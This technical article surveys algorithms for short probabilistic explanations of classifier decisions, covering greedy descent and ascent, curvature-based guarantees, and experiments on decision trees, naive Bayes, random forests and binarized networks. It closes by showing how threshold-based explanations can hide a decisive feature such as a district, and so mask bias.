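Removing feature i adds the mistakes that agree with the instance on the features still kept but differ from it in feature i. There are fewer such points when more features are kept. In the example, removing feature 3 adds one mistake if the other two features are kept, two if one is kept, and three if none is. The error is neither non-increasing nor supermodular, since removing feature 1 from {1} lowers it by 0.125, while removing feature 1 from the larger set {1, 2} raises it by 0.25.

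One could therefore limit the number of mistakes instead of their share. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* (Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider, 2026) defines explanations "with outliers" this way. Such a limit is monotone, so a single deletion pass ends at a subset-minimal set, just as it does at T = 1. For the loan applicant, allowing one mistake and testing the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives {3}, whereas the same pass with a precision threshold of 0.75 stopped at {1, 3}. The drawback is that the same number of mistakes can correspond to very different error rates, such as 25% for one mistake among four points and 0.1% for one among a thousand.

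Restricting the search to subsets of I doesn't make the least-error problem easy. In their proof of this, Bounia and Koriche wrongly assume that swapping a tree's two classes turns an error of 0.2 into 0.8. The swap also changes the instance's own class, so the error stays at 0.2. The claim still follows under Kozachinskiy's assumption, because we can take one of the hard trees and move to the other class every point that differs from the instance in exactly one feature. The full set of features is then an abductive explanation, and the precision of small sets hardly changes.

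### Greedy descent and greedy ascent

All sets of the same size leave the same number of points that agree with the instance, so among them the one with the fewest mistakes also has the lowest error. *Greedy descent* makes use of this:

1. Start from I.
2. Remove the feature whose removal leaves the fewest mistakes, and record the resulting set. Repeat until no features are left.
3. Among the sets with at most k features, return the one with the lowest error.

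Unlike a deletion pass, greedy descent has no threshold, so it can keep removing features after precision falls. This helps with the ten-feature function, whose only exceptions are the ten inputs that differ from the instance in one feature. A deletion pass fails at the first removal, but greedy descent continues and, for any size limit below ten, returns the empty set, whose error is about 0.01.

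The program can still make a mistake it can't undo. In the eleven-feature version, {11} has an error of about 0.01. But removing any one feature from the full set adds exactly one mistake, so the first choice is a tie. If the program removes one of the first ten features, it keeps feature 11 until last and finds {11}. If it removes feature 11, every later set has an error of at least 1/2. With k = 1, it then returns the empty set, whose error of 0.505 is about 52 times the lowest possible.

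*Greedy ascent* works in the other direction. It starts from the empty set, repeatedly adds the feature that leaves the fewest mistakes, and returns the lowest-error set found along the way. In the eleven-feature example, it chooses feature 11 first, because this leaves 10 mistakes while any other feature leaves 521. The method's guarantee depends on allowing it to add more than k features.

### Testing the guarantee

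Both guarantees depend on the *curvature* c of the mistake count, which measures how much a feature's effect depends on the other features. For each feature in I, compare the mistakes added by removing it from I with those added by removing it when it is the only feature kept:

c = 1 − the smallest value, over all i in I, of (μ(I without i) − μ(I)) ÷ (μ(∅) − μ({i}))

Here ∅ is the empty set. If every feature prevents the same number of mistakes whatever else is fixed, all the ratios are 1 and c = 0. Supermodularity keeps c between 0 and 1. If I is an abductive explanation, removing any feature from it adds at least one mistake, so c is below 1.

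Let p = c/(1 − c). Using a 2001 theorem by Victor Il'ev, Bounia and Koriche show that the error from greedy descent is at most (e^p − 1)/p times the lowest error of any subset of I within the size limit. For greedy ascent, they give the factor 1/(1 − c).

| Curvature c | p | Greedy descent: (e^p − 1)/p | Greedy ascent: 1/(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 (in the limit) | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
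| 2/3 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 9/10 | 9 | 900 | 10 |

The paper says that p is below 1, which would keep the factor for greedy descent below 1.72. But c < 1 only implies that p is finite, and p is below 1 only if c is below 1/2. In the paper's own example, the ratios are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3, so c = 2/3, p = 2 and the factor is about 3.2. The lowest error with one or two features is 0.5, so the theorem limits the error to 1.6, which rules nothing out. Greedy descent has an error of at most 0.625 in this example.

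For longer explanations, the factor can be too large to be useful. Suppose the class is 1 only if all eight features are 1, as they are for the instance. Removing one feature from the full set adds one mistake, while fixing one feature on its own removes 128, reducing the total from 255 to 127. This gives c = 127/128 and p = 127, so the factor is about 10⁵³. Yet greedy descent is optimal for this classifier, because all sets of the same size have the same error.

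A short calculation shows that this is typical. Suppose I is an abductive explanation with n features and p is at most 1, so c is at most 1/2. For each feature i in I, at least half of the mistakes that differ from the instance in i must agree with it on the rest of I. Points that differ in i and agree on the rest of I make up only one in 2ⁿ of all points, so the mistakes that differ in i make up at most 2 in 2ⁿ. Every mistake differs from the instance in at least one feature of I, so all mistakes together make up at most 2n in 2ⁿ. A long abductive explanation can therefore have a small factor only if the empty set already has high precision. For n = 10, mistakes make up under 2% of all points, so the empty set has a precision above 98%.

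The guarantee also depends on the choice of I. In the example where feature 1 alone is enough, if we start from the abductive explanation {2, …, 10}, the guarantee is relative only to subsets of those nine features, which don't include {1}. Starting from all ten features doesn't help, because removing feature 1 then adds no mistakes, so c = 1 and there is no finite factor.

Greedy ascent has further problems. The first is with the bound on the size of its result, which the paper gives as at most k × ⌈ln(2e/c)⌉ features, where the brackets mean rounding up. The proof replaces μ(∅) minus the smallest μ({i}) with 1/c, but in the three-feature example the difference is 5 − 2 = 3, while 1/c is 1.5. The expression 1/(1 − c) would fit this example, but substituting it doesn't repair the proof, because a later step assumes that some single feature at least halves the number of mistakes. In the ten-feature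 function, fixing one feature reduces the number of mistakes only from 10 to 9.

The size limit can also fail. For the eight-feature classifier with k = 2, the limit is four features. The method's printed stopping condition is never met, so the program adds and returns all eight features, with an error of 0.

The proof of the error factor also has a gap. It assumes that the same number of mistakes gives a lower error when more features are fixed, but the error is higher because fewer points remain. For example, four mistakes among 16 points are an error of 25%, but fixing another feature can leave the same four mistakes among eight points, an error of 50%. The proof for greedy descent avoids this problem because it compares only feature sets of equal size.

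### Linear models

Much better guarantees are possible for *linear models*, which add up the weights of the features that have the value 1 and answer "yes" if the total reaches a cut-off. Subercaseaux and colleagues give each feature a score. Its size is that of the feature's weight, and it is positive if the instance's value supports the decision and negative if it counts against it. They prove two things about precision, counted uniformly over yes/no features:

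- Among all sets of k features, the k features with the highest scores have the highest precision.
- Adding the feature with the next-highest score never lowers precision.

In the example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the cut-off is 5, and the instance is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Its total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the answer is "yes". The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1.

| Features with the highest scores | Precision |
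|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| {1} | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 7/8 |
| {1, 3, 4} | 1 |

The next-best pair, {1, 4}, has a precision of only 5/8.

A deletion pass can therefore be optimal. If it starts from all features and tests those with the lowest scores first, it moves up this table from the bottom until the next set would fall below T. After that, removing any other feature would also fail, because no set of that size has higher precision than the one in the table, so the result is a minimum-size set. Izza and colleagues use this order for naive Bayes classifiers with two classes and yes/no features. In the radio-station example, no explanation is shorter than {1, 5} at T = 0.85.

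Computing precision exactly is still hard for linear models in general, and estimating it by sampling can give the wrong answer when a set's precision is very close to the threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore pick a new threshold at random between T − ε and T + ε, which is unlikely to be that close to any of the relevant precisions. With probability at least 1 − α, their algorithm returns a minimum-size set for that threshold, in time roughly proportional to d/(ε²α²). A user who cares most about length can have the algorithm pick between T − ε and T instead. The resulting set is then no larger than the smallest T-sufficient set, and its precision is at least T − ε.

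Ranking by score also works if every feature independently has the value 1 with the same probability. It can fail if the probabilities differ, because fixing a feature with a large weight gains little when that feature almost always has the instance's value.

### Trees with few paths to one class

Ordyniak and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a minimum-size T-sufficient set for a decision tree with yes/no features. Its running time is linear in the number of features when the number of paths to one of the two classes is fixed. They prove similar results for decision lists and decision sets with a fixed number of rules.

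The algorithm treats two features as the same type if they appear in the same way on all h paths. Such features are interchangeable, so it only has to decide how many of each type to keep. The paper proves that this choice can be restricted further. For all but one type, the algorithm only needs to consider keeping all the features, none of them, or exactly one, with at most h types keeping exactly one.

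The upper bound on the running time contains the factor 4^(3^h), which is about 6 × 10⁴⁸ for h = 4. This bound allows for 3^h types of features. A tree with few features has far fewer types, so the actual running time may be much shorter. The authors ask whether a much faster algorithm exists.

### Guarantees for most instances

An algorithm can also avoid the hardness results if it is allowed to fail on some instances. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) describes one that works for any classifier with yes/no features and needs only the classifier's outputs. The user chooses an allowed error and a failure probability. For an instance drawn uniformly at random, the algorithm returns a set of features within the allowed error, except with the chosen failure probability. The size of this set is polynomial in the inverses of the two chosen numbers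 and in the average length of the shortest exact explanation over all instances. It doesn't depend on the total number of features.

Clifford Smyth proved that a classifier whose exact explanations are short on average is close to some shallow decision tree. The method follows only the path that the instance would take through such a tree, without building the tree. It adds one feature at a time, then checks the error by sampling.

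It chooses features by *noise sensitivity*, how often the class changes when each feature is redrawn at random with a small probability. This works even on the example that misleads Anchors, in which the class depends only on whether features 1 and 2 are equal. If the probability of redrawing is 0.1, each feature flips 5% of the time and the class changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing either feature 1 or feature 2 lowers the rate of class changes to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant feature doesn't affect it.

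This guarantee may not cover the instance someone wants explained. In the earlier example, the classifier answers "yes" only if all eight features are 1. Each of the 255 other inputs has an exact explanation of length 1, so the average length is about 1.03. If the algorithm may fail on 1% of instances, it may fail on the only input that gets a "yes", which is also the only one with a long explanation.

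Bounia and Koriche object that real instances are rarely uniformly random and that the size limit is mainly of theoretical interest. They say the limit grows with the twelfth power of 1/(allowed error) and the ninth power of 1/(allowed failure rate). With both set to 10%, the limit comes to 10²¹ features, and the formulas in Blanc and colleagues' proof give even higher powers.

### Explaining the whole model

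Bassan and colleagues obtain guarantees by averaging precision over all instances. Greedy removal then ends at a subset-minimal set, as described earlier. It takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any classifier that is fast to run if the averages are over a fixed dataset. They also prove that finding a subset-minimal set for a single decision of a neural network or tree ensemble remains hard even with a fixed dataset, unless P = NP.

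For the fewest-features problem, the greedy algorithm starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises average precision most. If the features are independent, average precision is supermodular, so a feature contributes more when more of the others are already fixed. In the loan example, fixing the guarantor raises average precision by about 0.03 (from 0.531 to 0.5625) when it is fixed first, but by 0.125 (from 0.875 to 1) when debt and income are already fixed.

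The length of the greedy result is then within a factor of the order of

1/(1 − c) + ln(1 ÷ the lowest average precision of any single feature)

of the smallest possible, where c is the curvature of average precision. With two classes, average precision is never below 1/2, so the logarithm is at most 0.69 and the curvature matters most. The printed formula for it divides a feature's last contribution by its first, which suits functions whose contributions shrink as the set grows. For the loan classifier, it gives c = −1/3. Turning the fraction over gives 3/4, so the first term is 4.

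This theorem covers neural networks and tree ensembles, but it requires both a fixed dataset and independent features, and few real datasets have independent features. The same paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the shortest explanation of a single decision within any bounded factor, even if the dataset contains only one point.

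## How much shorter do explanations get, and at what cost?

Cases where greedy removal fails are easy to construct but seem to be rare in trained decision trees. In their paper on probabilistic abductive explanations, Izza and colleagues compared greedy sets with minimum-size sets on seven public datasets. They explained up to 500 instances per dataset, using trees with between 71 and 3,261 nodes. Each deletion pass started from the features on the instance's path and first tested those whose removal would lower precision least.

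### Decision trees

The table gives the average number of features in the greedy sets. The last two columns are for T = 0.90.

| Dataset | On the path | T = 1 | T = 0.95 | T = 0.90 | Average precision | Subset-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 10.7 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| dermatology | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 98.8% | 100% |
| kr-vs-kp | 6.6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 95.4% | 99.0% |
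| letter | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 97.8% | 100% |
| soybean | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| spambase | 8.5 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 92.2% | 100% |
| texture | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 99.4% | 100% |

Averaged over the seven datasets, the path has 8.1 features, and the explanations have 6.4 at T = 1, 5.4 at T = 0.95 and 5.0 at T = 0.90. More than half of the total reduction happens at T = 1, without any loss of precision, because it comes from removing path features that an exact explanation doesn't need. The effect of lowering the threshold varies widely between datasets. Explanations shrink from 7.5 features to 2.4 on *spambase*, a spam recognition task, but only from 8.2 to 7.8 on *letter*, where the task is to recognise printed letters.

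The greedy sets are almost as short as possible. The largest gap is on *adult* (predicting income from census data) at T = 0.90, where greedy sets average 5.8 features and minimum-size sets average 5.6. In that setting, about 18 in 500 greedy sets contain a smaller set that also meets the threshold. On average, a greedy explanation took at most 0.01 seconds to compute, while a minimum-size one took between 0.35 and 18.28 seconds on the same laptop.

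These small gaps may not be exact. On *letter* at T = 1, the longest minimum-size set has 12 features and the longest greedy set has 11, which is impossible if both programs explained the same instances.

In their later paper on locally minimal explanations, Izza and colleagues say that 99.8% of the greedy sets for trees were subset-minimal. That figure matches the average over the seven datasets at T = 0.95, while the average at T = 0.90 is 99.1%.

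The starting set and the order both made this a fairly easy test. The average path has only 5 to 12 features, so there are few combinations for a pass to miss. The paper's order also often gave better results than testing features as listed. A pass over all features in column order might do worse, but the paper gives no figures for one.

The later paper also repeats the experiment at T = 0.90 with sampling instead of exact counting. The average lengths differ from those in the table by at most 0.2 features, so the estimates did little harm. Each explanation took between 0.13 and 2.06 seconds on average. (The text describes the exact solver as faster, but the published times show the opposite on all eight datasets.)

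### Decision diagrams

Lowering the threshold T often shortens explanations for decision diagrams only slightly. Izza and colleagues tested six datasets with six to nine features, using up to 100 instances each. For *lending*, the average greedy set shrinks from 7.9 features at T = 1 to 7.4 at T = 0.90, and for *tic_tac_toe*, from 7.8 to 7.5.

Small feature spaces make such results likely. Each square in noughts and crosses has three possible values, so two free squares have nine combinations. A single exception among them lowers precision to 8/9, or about 0.89, which is too low for T = 0.90. The dataset *corral*, with six yes/no features, shows the same effect at a different threshold. Its explanations have three features at T = 0.95 and two at T = 0.90, where the average precision is 93.8%. One exception among the 16 combinations of four free features would give that precision.

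On every dataset, at least 94.6% of the greedy sets were subset-minimal. Computing a greedy set took at most 1.57 seconds on average, compared with up to 24.65 seconds for a minimum-size set.

### Naive Bayes classifiers

The gains are larger for naive Bayes classifiers whose exact explanations are long. Izza and colleagues used ten datasets with 10 to 37 features and up to 200 instances each. The pass started from an abductive explanation and first tested the features that could lower the classifier's total the least. It ran only if that explanation was longer than a target of nine, seven or four features; otherwise, the program returned the exact explanation unchanged.

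These are the results for the four datasets with the longest exact explanations, at T = 0.95 and with a target of seven:

| Dataset | Exact | Approximate | Average precision | Seven features or fewer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agaricus | 10.3 | 5.3 | 96.6% | 92% | 1.27 |
| mushroom | 10.7 | 5.1 | 96.5% | 90% | 1.13 |
| chess | 12.1 | 5.5 | 97.9% | 64% | 0.48 |
| kr-vs-kp | 12.2 | 6.0 | 97.9% | 64% | 0.45 |

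Explanations became about half as long on average. On the other six datasets, exact explanations already averaged only 4.2 to 6.8 features, and only those for *adult* became noticeably shorter (from 6.8 to 5.9). Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that 0.95 is a good precision threshold for short and precise explanations.

Explanation lengths vary widely around the averages. On *chess*, the average is 5.5 features, but more than a third of the explanations still have over seven. The average precision also includes explanations that the program never shortened, which have a precision of 1, so the average for the shortened ones is lower than the figure in the table.

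Seven features may also be too high a target. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, cite psychological studies suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. At T = 0.95, 55% of the explanations for *agaricus* and 43% of those for *kr-vs-kp* met a target of four features.

### Random forests

Some of the largest reductions come from random forests. Izza and colleagues tested forests on 17 datasets at T = 0.95, estimating precision by sampling. They started from an abductive explanation and used sampling to rank the features. Averaged over the datasets, exact explanations have 8.4 features and approximate ones 4.0. Here is a selection:

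| Dataset | Features | Exact | Approximate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 34 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| soybean | 35 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.97 |
| german | 21 | 12.3 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| recidivism | 15 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 |

The passes took between 0.13 and 6.59 seconds on average. (The text gives a maximum of 4.8 seconds, but the table has two higher values.)

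A forest can need many features for an exact explanation because enough unlikely votes could overturn the majority. In the 21-feature majority vote, an exact explanation needs 11 features, but seven were enough at T = 0.95. The reduction is much greater on *ionosphere*, a dataset of radar measurements, presumably because a few features settle most of the votes and the exact explanation needs many others to exclude rare exceptions.

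By contrast, no precision threshold above 1/2 can shorten the explanations of a classifier that has perfectly learned the parity rule in *parity5+5*. The class depends on whether the number of "yes" values among five relevant features is odd or even, and the other five features are irrelevant. Every exact explanation therefore consists of the five relevant features. If one of them is freed, half of the inputs have an odd number of "yes" values and half an even number, so the precision falls to exactly 1/2. Freeing more of the relevant features leaves it at 1/2.

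The forest's exact explanations average 6.8 features, more than the five that the rule depends on. The forest probably learned the rule imperfectly, so an exact explanation needs extra features to rule out the forest's mistakes. Allowing exceptions can remove some of these extra features but hardly any of the five, which would explain why the average falls only to 6.4. A better search couldn't lower it much further, because the limit comes from the function itself.

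Izza and colleagues don't report how many of the forest explanations are subset-minimal. This would be easy to check for short explanations, because a set of three features has only seven proper subsets and a program could estimate the precision of each by sampling. Checking whether a different set of features would give a shorter explanation is much harder, since the starting explanation for *ionosphere* has over 20 features.

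The experiments also don't measure the precision of a random set of three features. If the forest assigns most of the feature space to one class, almost any small set will have high precision for instances of that class, so a reduction from 21.5 features to 2.9 is weak evidence that the algorithm chose the remaining features well.

### Binarized neural networks

Explanations of neural networks can also be shortened a lot, but this takes much longer than finding exact explanations. Izza and colleagues ran 100 tests on each of their seven binarized networks for pairs of MNIST handwritten digits, with T = 0.99 and approximate model counting. Each counting call could take up to 120 seconds and each explanation up to 600.

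| Digits | Exact, pixels | Approximate, pixels | Seconds for exact | Seconds to shorten | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 0.51 | 345.24 | 11 |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 0.52 | 125.69 | 0 |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 0.47 | 27.76 | 0 |
| 1 and 8 | 29.3 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 150.10 | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 29.6 | 12.6 | 0.48 | 169.04 | 0 |
| 3 and 8 | 29.7 | 11.8 | 0.48 | 118.16 | 0 |
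| 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 0.47 | 87.81 | 0 |

The explanations shrink from about 27 pixels to 11 on average, although the threshold allows only one exception in a hundred. For the digits 0 and 8, shortening an explanation takes almost 700 times as long as finding the exact one.

These exact explanations are already much shorter than the explanations of about 500 pixels that Ignatiev and colleagues found for other small digit-classifying networks, so results for one kind of network may not carry over to another. The paper also doesn't report measured precisions for these explanations or check whether they are subset-minimal. Checking all 1,023 proper subsets of a ten-pixel set by model counting would be slow.

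### A fixed limit of seven features

A precision threshold may leave an explanation long, whereas a size limit keeps it short but may let precision fall. Bounia and Koriche tested greedy descent and greedy ascent on decision trees with a limit of seven features, and published results for 25 datasets, using up to 150 test instances from each. Both methods chose only from the features on the instance's path through the tree and looked for the set with the lowest error. Each yes/no condition in the tree, such as "age over 40", counted as a separate feature.

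The average errors range from 0.03 to 0.38. Greedy descent and greedy ascent differ by at most 0.02 on any dataset, and each took less than 0.1 seconds per explanation. An exact solver had up to 30 minutes for each one. These are five of the results:

| Dataset | Conditions on the path | Error, greedy descent | Error, exact solver | Solver's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient treatment | 8.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 24 s |
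| employee attrition | 10.6 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1,017 s |
| contraceptive | 10.8 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 1,096 s |
| mnist38 | 17.9 | 0.38 | no result | timeout |
| farm ads | 23.2 | 0.13 | no result | timeout |

On ten of the 25 datasets, the solver always finished, and greedy descent's error was within 0.01 of the solver's. On seven more, the solver sometimes ran out of time and returned a worse set than the greedy methods found. On the remaining eight, the solver never completed a search. The greedy methods therefore look nearly optimal on the easier datasets, but there is no completed search to compare them with on the hardest ones.

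On *mnist38*, where the task is to distinguish 3 from 8, an error of 0.38 means the explanation fails for more than a third of the inputs it covers. Seven conditions are too few for this tree, at least when a program chooses them greedily from the path.

The averages probably leave out the easy instances. On the *glass* dataset, paths average only 5.4 conditions, yet the reported error is 0.26. When a path has seven conditions or fewer, a program can keep all of them and have no error, so the errors seem to come mainly from instances with longer paths.

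*Spambase* appears in both tree experiments, but the results differ. Izza and colleagues needed only 2.4 features for a precision of 92.2%, while greedy descent kept 6.9 conditions and still had an error of 0.23. The experiments used different trees and counted inputs differently. If "age over 30" and "age over 40" are separate features, a uniform count includes impossible inputs in which someone is over 40 but not over 30. Precision therefore depends on how one divides the inputs into features as well as on the classifier.

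### Weights instead of a set

Koriche and colleagues also limit the size of an explanation, but they give each chosen feature a weight. For example, a loan's interest rate of 8% could consist of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. The weights must add up to the model's output for the instance. The explanation then covers all inputs with the same weighted total, including any that differ from the instance on the chosen features.

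One way to choose the weights is with an exact optimizer. On small and medium-sized datasets, it proves within seconds that its result is optimal for the sampled inputs, but it can't do so on the largest ones. Another way is a fast approximate method, whose error rarely differs from the optimizer's by more than a few hundredths. Both consistently had lower errors than LIME in tests on classification and regression.

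The theoretical guarantee depends heavily on how closely the random inputs resemble the instance. The error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times a second error, which measures how far the weighted sum is from the model on those inputs. The size limit is k, and a larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to the instance. For k = 7, the factor is 128 when all inputs count equally (σ = 0), which makes the guarantee almost useless. At σ = 3, where each feature differs from the instance about 5% of the time, the factor is only 1.4.

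### Anchors on the same trees

Anchors needs only a classifier's outputs, whereas the greedy method for trees uses the tree itself. Izza and colleagues ran Anchors on their seven decision trees with its default threshold of 0.95, sampling from the training data in one run and from uniformly distributed data in another. They then measured the precision of every explanation uniformly over the feature space.

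| Dataset | Greedy, T = 0.95 | Anchors, training data | Anchors, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 6.3 features, 98.6% | 7.0 features, 76.8% | 10.0 features, 93.7% |
| dermatology | 4.1 features, 99.7% | 4.8 features, 32.9% | 13.1 features, 87.2% |
| kr-vs-kp | 4.0 features, 98.1% | 7.9 features, 69.4% | 3.6 features, 97.3% |
| letter | 8.0 features, 99.5% | 13.2 features, 71.3% | 13.7 features, 66.3% |
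| soybean | 6.4 features, 99.8% | 8.6 features, 33.6% | 19.2 features, 75.0% |
| spambase | 3.8 features, 96.5% | 6.3 features, 63.3% | 28.0 features, 65.3% |
| texture | 5.4 features, 99.4% | 16.5 features, 32.2% | 17.5 features, 31.6% |

Anchors searched for rules that hold for inputs like the training data, but the experiment measured their precision over all possible inputs, so the low precisions in the middle column don't show that Anchors failed at its task. For *dermatology*, switching to uniform data raises the precision from 32.9% to 87.2%, but makes the explanations almost three times as long.

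The last column is stronger evidence against Anchors, because there Anchors samples from roughly the distribution used to score it. Even so, its average precision reaches 95% only on *kr-vs-kp*, where its explanations are also shorter than the greedy ones. Izza and colleagues point out that the software can generate samples outside the intended distribution, which may be part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

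Anchors often chose features that the tree never tested on the instance's path. On *texture*, these made up more than 80% of its explanations. A feature off the path can still help to predict the class when other features are free, so choosing one isn't necessarily a mistake. Anchors was also slower on every dataset, averaging from about one second to 835 seconds per explanation.

The comparison favours the greedy method, which can compute precision exactly and is scored on the same quantity it controls. A fairer test would also measure the greedy sets' precision on real data, but the paper reports only their uniform precision.

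### Larger models

Recent work on larger neural networks mostly keeps the exact guarantee, T = 1, and tries to verify it with less computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* replaces the network with a smaller, abstract one. Any set of features that is sufficient for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original, though it may contain unnecessary ones. The method then adds detail to the abstract network step by step, shortening the explanation until it is minimal for the original.

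*FAME* uses bounds on the network's output to discard irrelevant features without testing them in a fixed order. The result may be longer than a truly minimal explanation, so the method also estimates how much longer it could be. It looks for altered inputs that change the decision, which can show that certain features are necessary, and can then shorten the result with VeriX+. *FAME* reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VeriX+ alone on medium-sized to large networks.

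Greedy removal is still the standard baseline. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate networks for single features or small groups of them. It compares its new algorithms with two greedy ones, one that tests features in a fixed order and one that tests them from least to most sensitive. Each job had a graphics processor and 128 GB of memory, far more than the laptop used to explain the decision trees. These experiments concern exact sufficiency, so they don't show how much a threshold such as 0.95 would shorten the explanations.

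*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies greedy removal to the written reasoning of language models, removing steps for as long as the model's final answer stays the same. The study compares the result with deleting the same number of steps at random, since the answer may stay the same by chance when some of a long text is deleted. The same comparison for the random forests could show how much of the high precision comes from the choice of features.

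## When does an explanation that passes the threshold mislead?

A short explanation can mislead even if the program computed every precision exactly and found the smallest set that passes. Suppose a bank's classifier uses two features. Feature 1 is "yes" if the applicant's income is high enough, and feature 2 is the applicant's home district, numbered from 0 to 19. The classifier approves the loan unless the income is too low or the district is 0:

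κ(x) = approve exactly when x₁ = yes and x₂ ≠ 0

An applicant from district 5 has a high enough income, so the classifier approves the loan. The threshold is T = 0.95.

| Features kept | Points that agree | Approved among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1} income | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |
| {2} district | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| none | 40 | 19 | 0.475 |

Both removal orders return {1}, which is also the minimum-size set. The explanation is "income is high enough", with a precision of 19/20.

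### A dropped feature can be decisive

Nobody from district 0 gets a loan. But an auditor checking whether the bank discriminates by district may see that the explanation doesn't mention district and conclude that it played no part in the decision.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or postcode, could change it. They prove that a decision is biased if and only if every exact abductive explanation for it contains a protected feature. Our applicant's only exact explanation is {1, 2}, which includes the district, so the decision is biased. At T = 0.95, the only minimal explanation is {1}, which omits the district, so the same test would wrongly find the decision unbiased.

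The same thing happens in one of their own examples. A college admits applicants with good grades if they pass the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich town. His two abductive explanations are "good grades and male" and "good grades and rich town", so the decision is biased. But an applicant with good grades is admitted in seven of the eight combinations of exam result, sex and town, so at T = 0.85 a deletion pass that starts from either explanation returns "good grades" alone.

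Half of the theorem still holds when the threshold is below 1. If every locally minimal explanation contains a protected feature, the decision is biased. This is because the unprotected features together are sufficient for any unbiased decision, and removing features from that set gives a locally minimal explanation with no protected feature. But if some explanation contains no protected feature, the auditor cannot tell from it whether the decision is biased.

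Lowering the threshold also hides evidence that the district affects the decision. With T = 1, the explanation always mentions the district for 20 of the 40 possible applicants. With T = 0.95, it always mentions the district for only one, the applicant from district 0 whose income is high enough.

The auditor doesn't need explanations to answer this question. Under Darwiche and Hirth's definition, the auditor only has to keep the applicant's income fixed, try all twenty districts and see whether the decision changes.

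### The exceptions can be a definite group

The rule "income is high enough" has a precision of 95%, but its errors are not random. The classifier is deterministic, and the rule fails every time for people from district 0 and never for anyone else.

Exceptions can also be spread evenly. Suppose a third feature is the number of the office that handles the application, also from 0 to 19, and the classifier refuses applicants with a high enough income only when their office and district numbers are equal. The precision of {1} is again 0.95 (380/400), but the rule now holds for 95% of the points in every district. Precision alone therefore can't show whether an explanation's exceptions are concentrated or spread evenly.

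A threshold does protect large groups to some extent. If a group makes up a share q of the inputs that an explanation covers, the error within the group is at most (1 − T)/q, because at worst all the exceptions belong to that group. With T = 0.95, this gives:

| Group's share of covered inputs | Highest possible error within the group |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% |
| 1/5 | 25% |
| 1/10 | 50% |
| 1/20 or less | 100% |

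Raising T shrinks the groups for which the explanation can be wrong, but doesn't eliminate them. With T = 0.99, a bank that serves 100 districts could refuse everyone from one of them, and the explanation for approved applicants from the other districts would still be "income is high enough".

The group can also be defined by a combination of features rather than by the value of one. Five yes/no features have 32 combinations, so at T = 0.95 a pass can drop all five even if one combination always leads to a refusal.

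### Precision depends on who applies

The 95% figure weights every district equally. If 40% of the real applicants with a high enough income live in district 0, the precision among real applicants is only 60%. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) makes this dependence explicit by defining an anchor's precision relative to a given distribution.

Precision can therefore change while the classifier stays the same. If the bank opens a branch in district 0 and the district's share of these applicants rises from 5% to 40%, the precision of the same explanation falls from 95% to 60%. An exact explanation has a precision of 1 under every distribution because it has no exceptions.

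The uniform count can also underestimate precision. If nobody from district 0 applies, "income is high enough" has no exceptions among real applicants. But at T = 0.96, a program that counts uniformly would still keep the district in the explanation.

An explanation's precision can depend heavily on the distribution of inputs, so a precision means little unless the distribution is stated with it. In the majority vote of five features, the explanation {4, 5} has a precision of 0.875 under the uniform distribution. Under the distribution that Koriche and colleagues use, which favours inputs close to the instance, its precision is 0.9999 at σ = 3.

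### Two explanations can contradict each other

A bank refuses a loan to an applicant from district 0 with a high enough income. Its explanation is "lives in district 0", which has precision 1. She then learns that the bank approved a friend's loan because "income is high enough", which is also true of her. Both explanations pass the threshold, but together they imply that the bank should both approve and refuse her loan.

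Let S be a sufficient set for an instance v with class c, and let S′ be a sufficient set for an instance v′ with a different class c′. At T = 1, no point x can match both explanations by agreeing with v on S and with v′ on S′.

1. Because S is sufficient for v, κ(x) = c.
2. Because S′ is sufficient for v′, κ(x) = c′.
3. The classifier gives x only one class, and c and c′ are different, so there is no such point.

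S and S′ must therefore share a feature on which v and v′ differ. Otherwise, we could build x by copying v on S and v′ on S′ and choosing any values for the remaining features. The friend's exact explanation, "income is high enough and lives in district 5", conflicts with "lives in district 0" on the district feature. When precision is below 1, the first two steps fail, because x may be an exception to either explanation.

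Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, call the absence of such contradictions *coherence*. They show how it can fail with the example of a classifier that recognises mammals. If a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs, the platypus matches both explanations.

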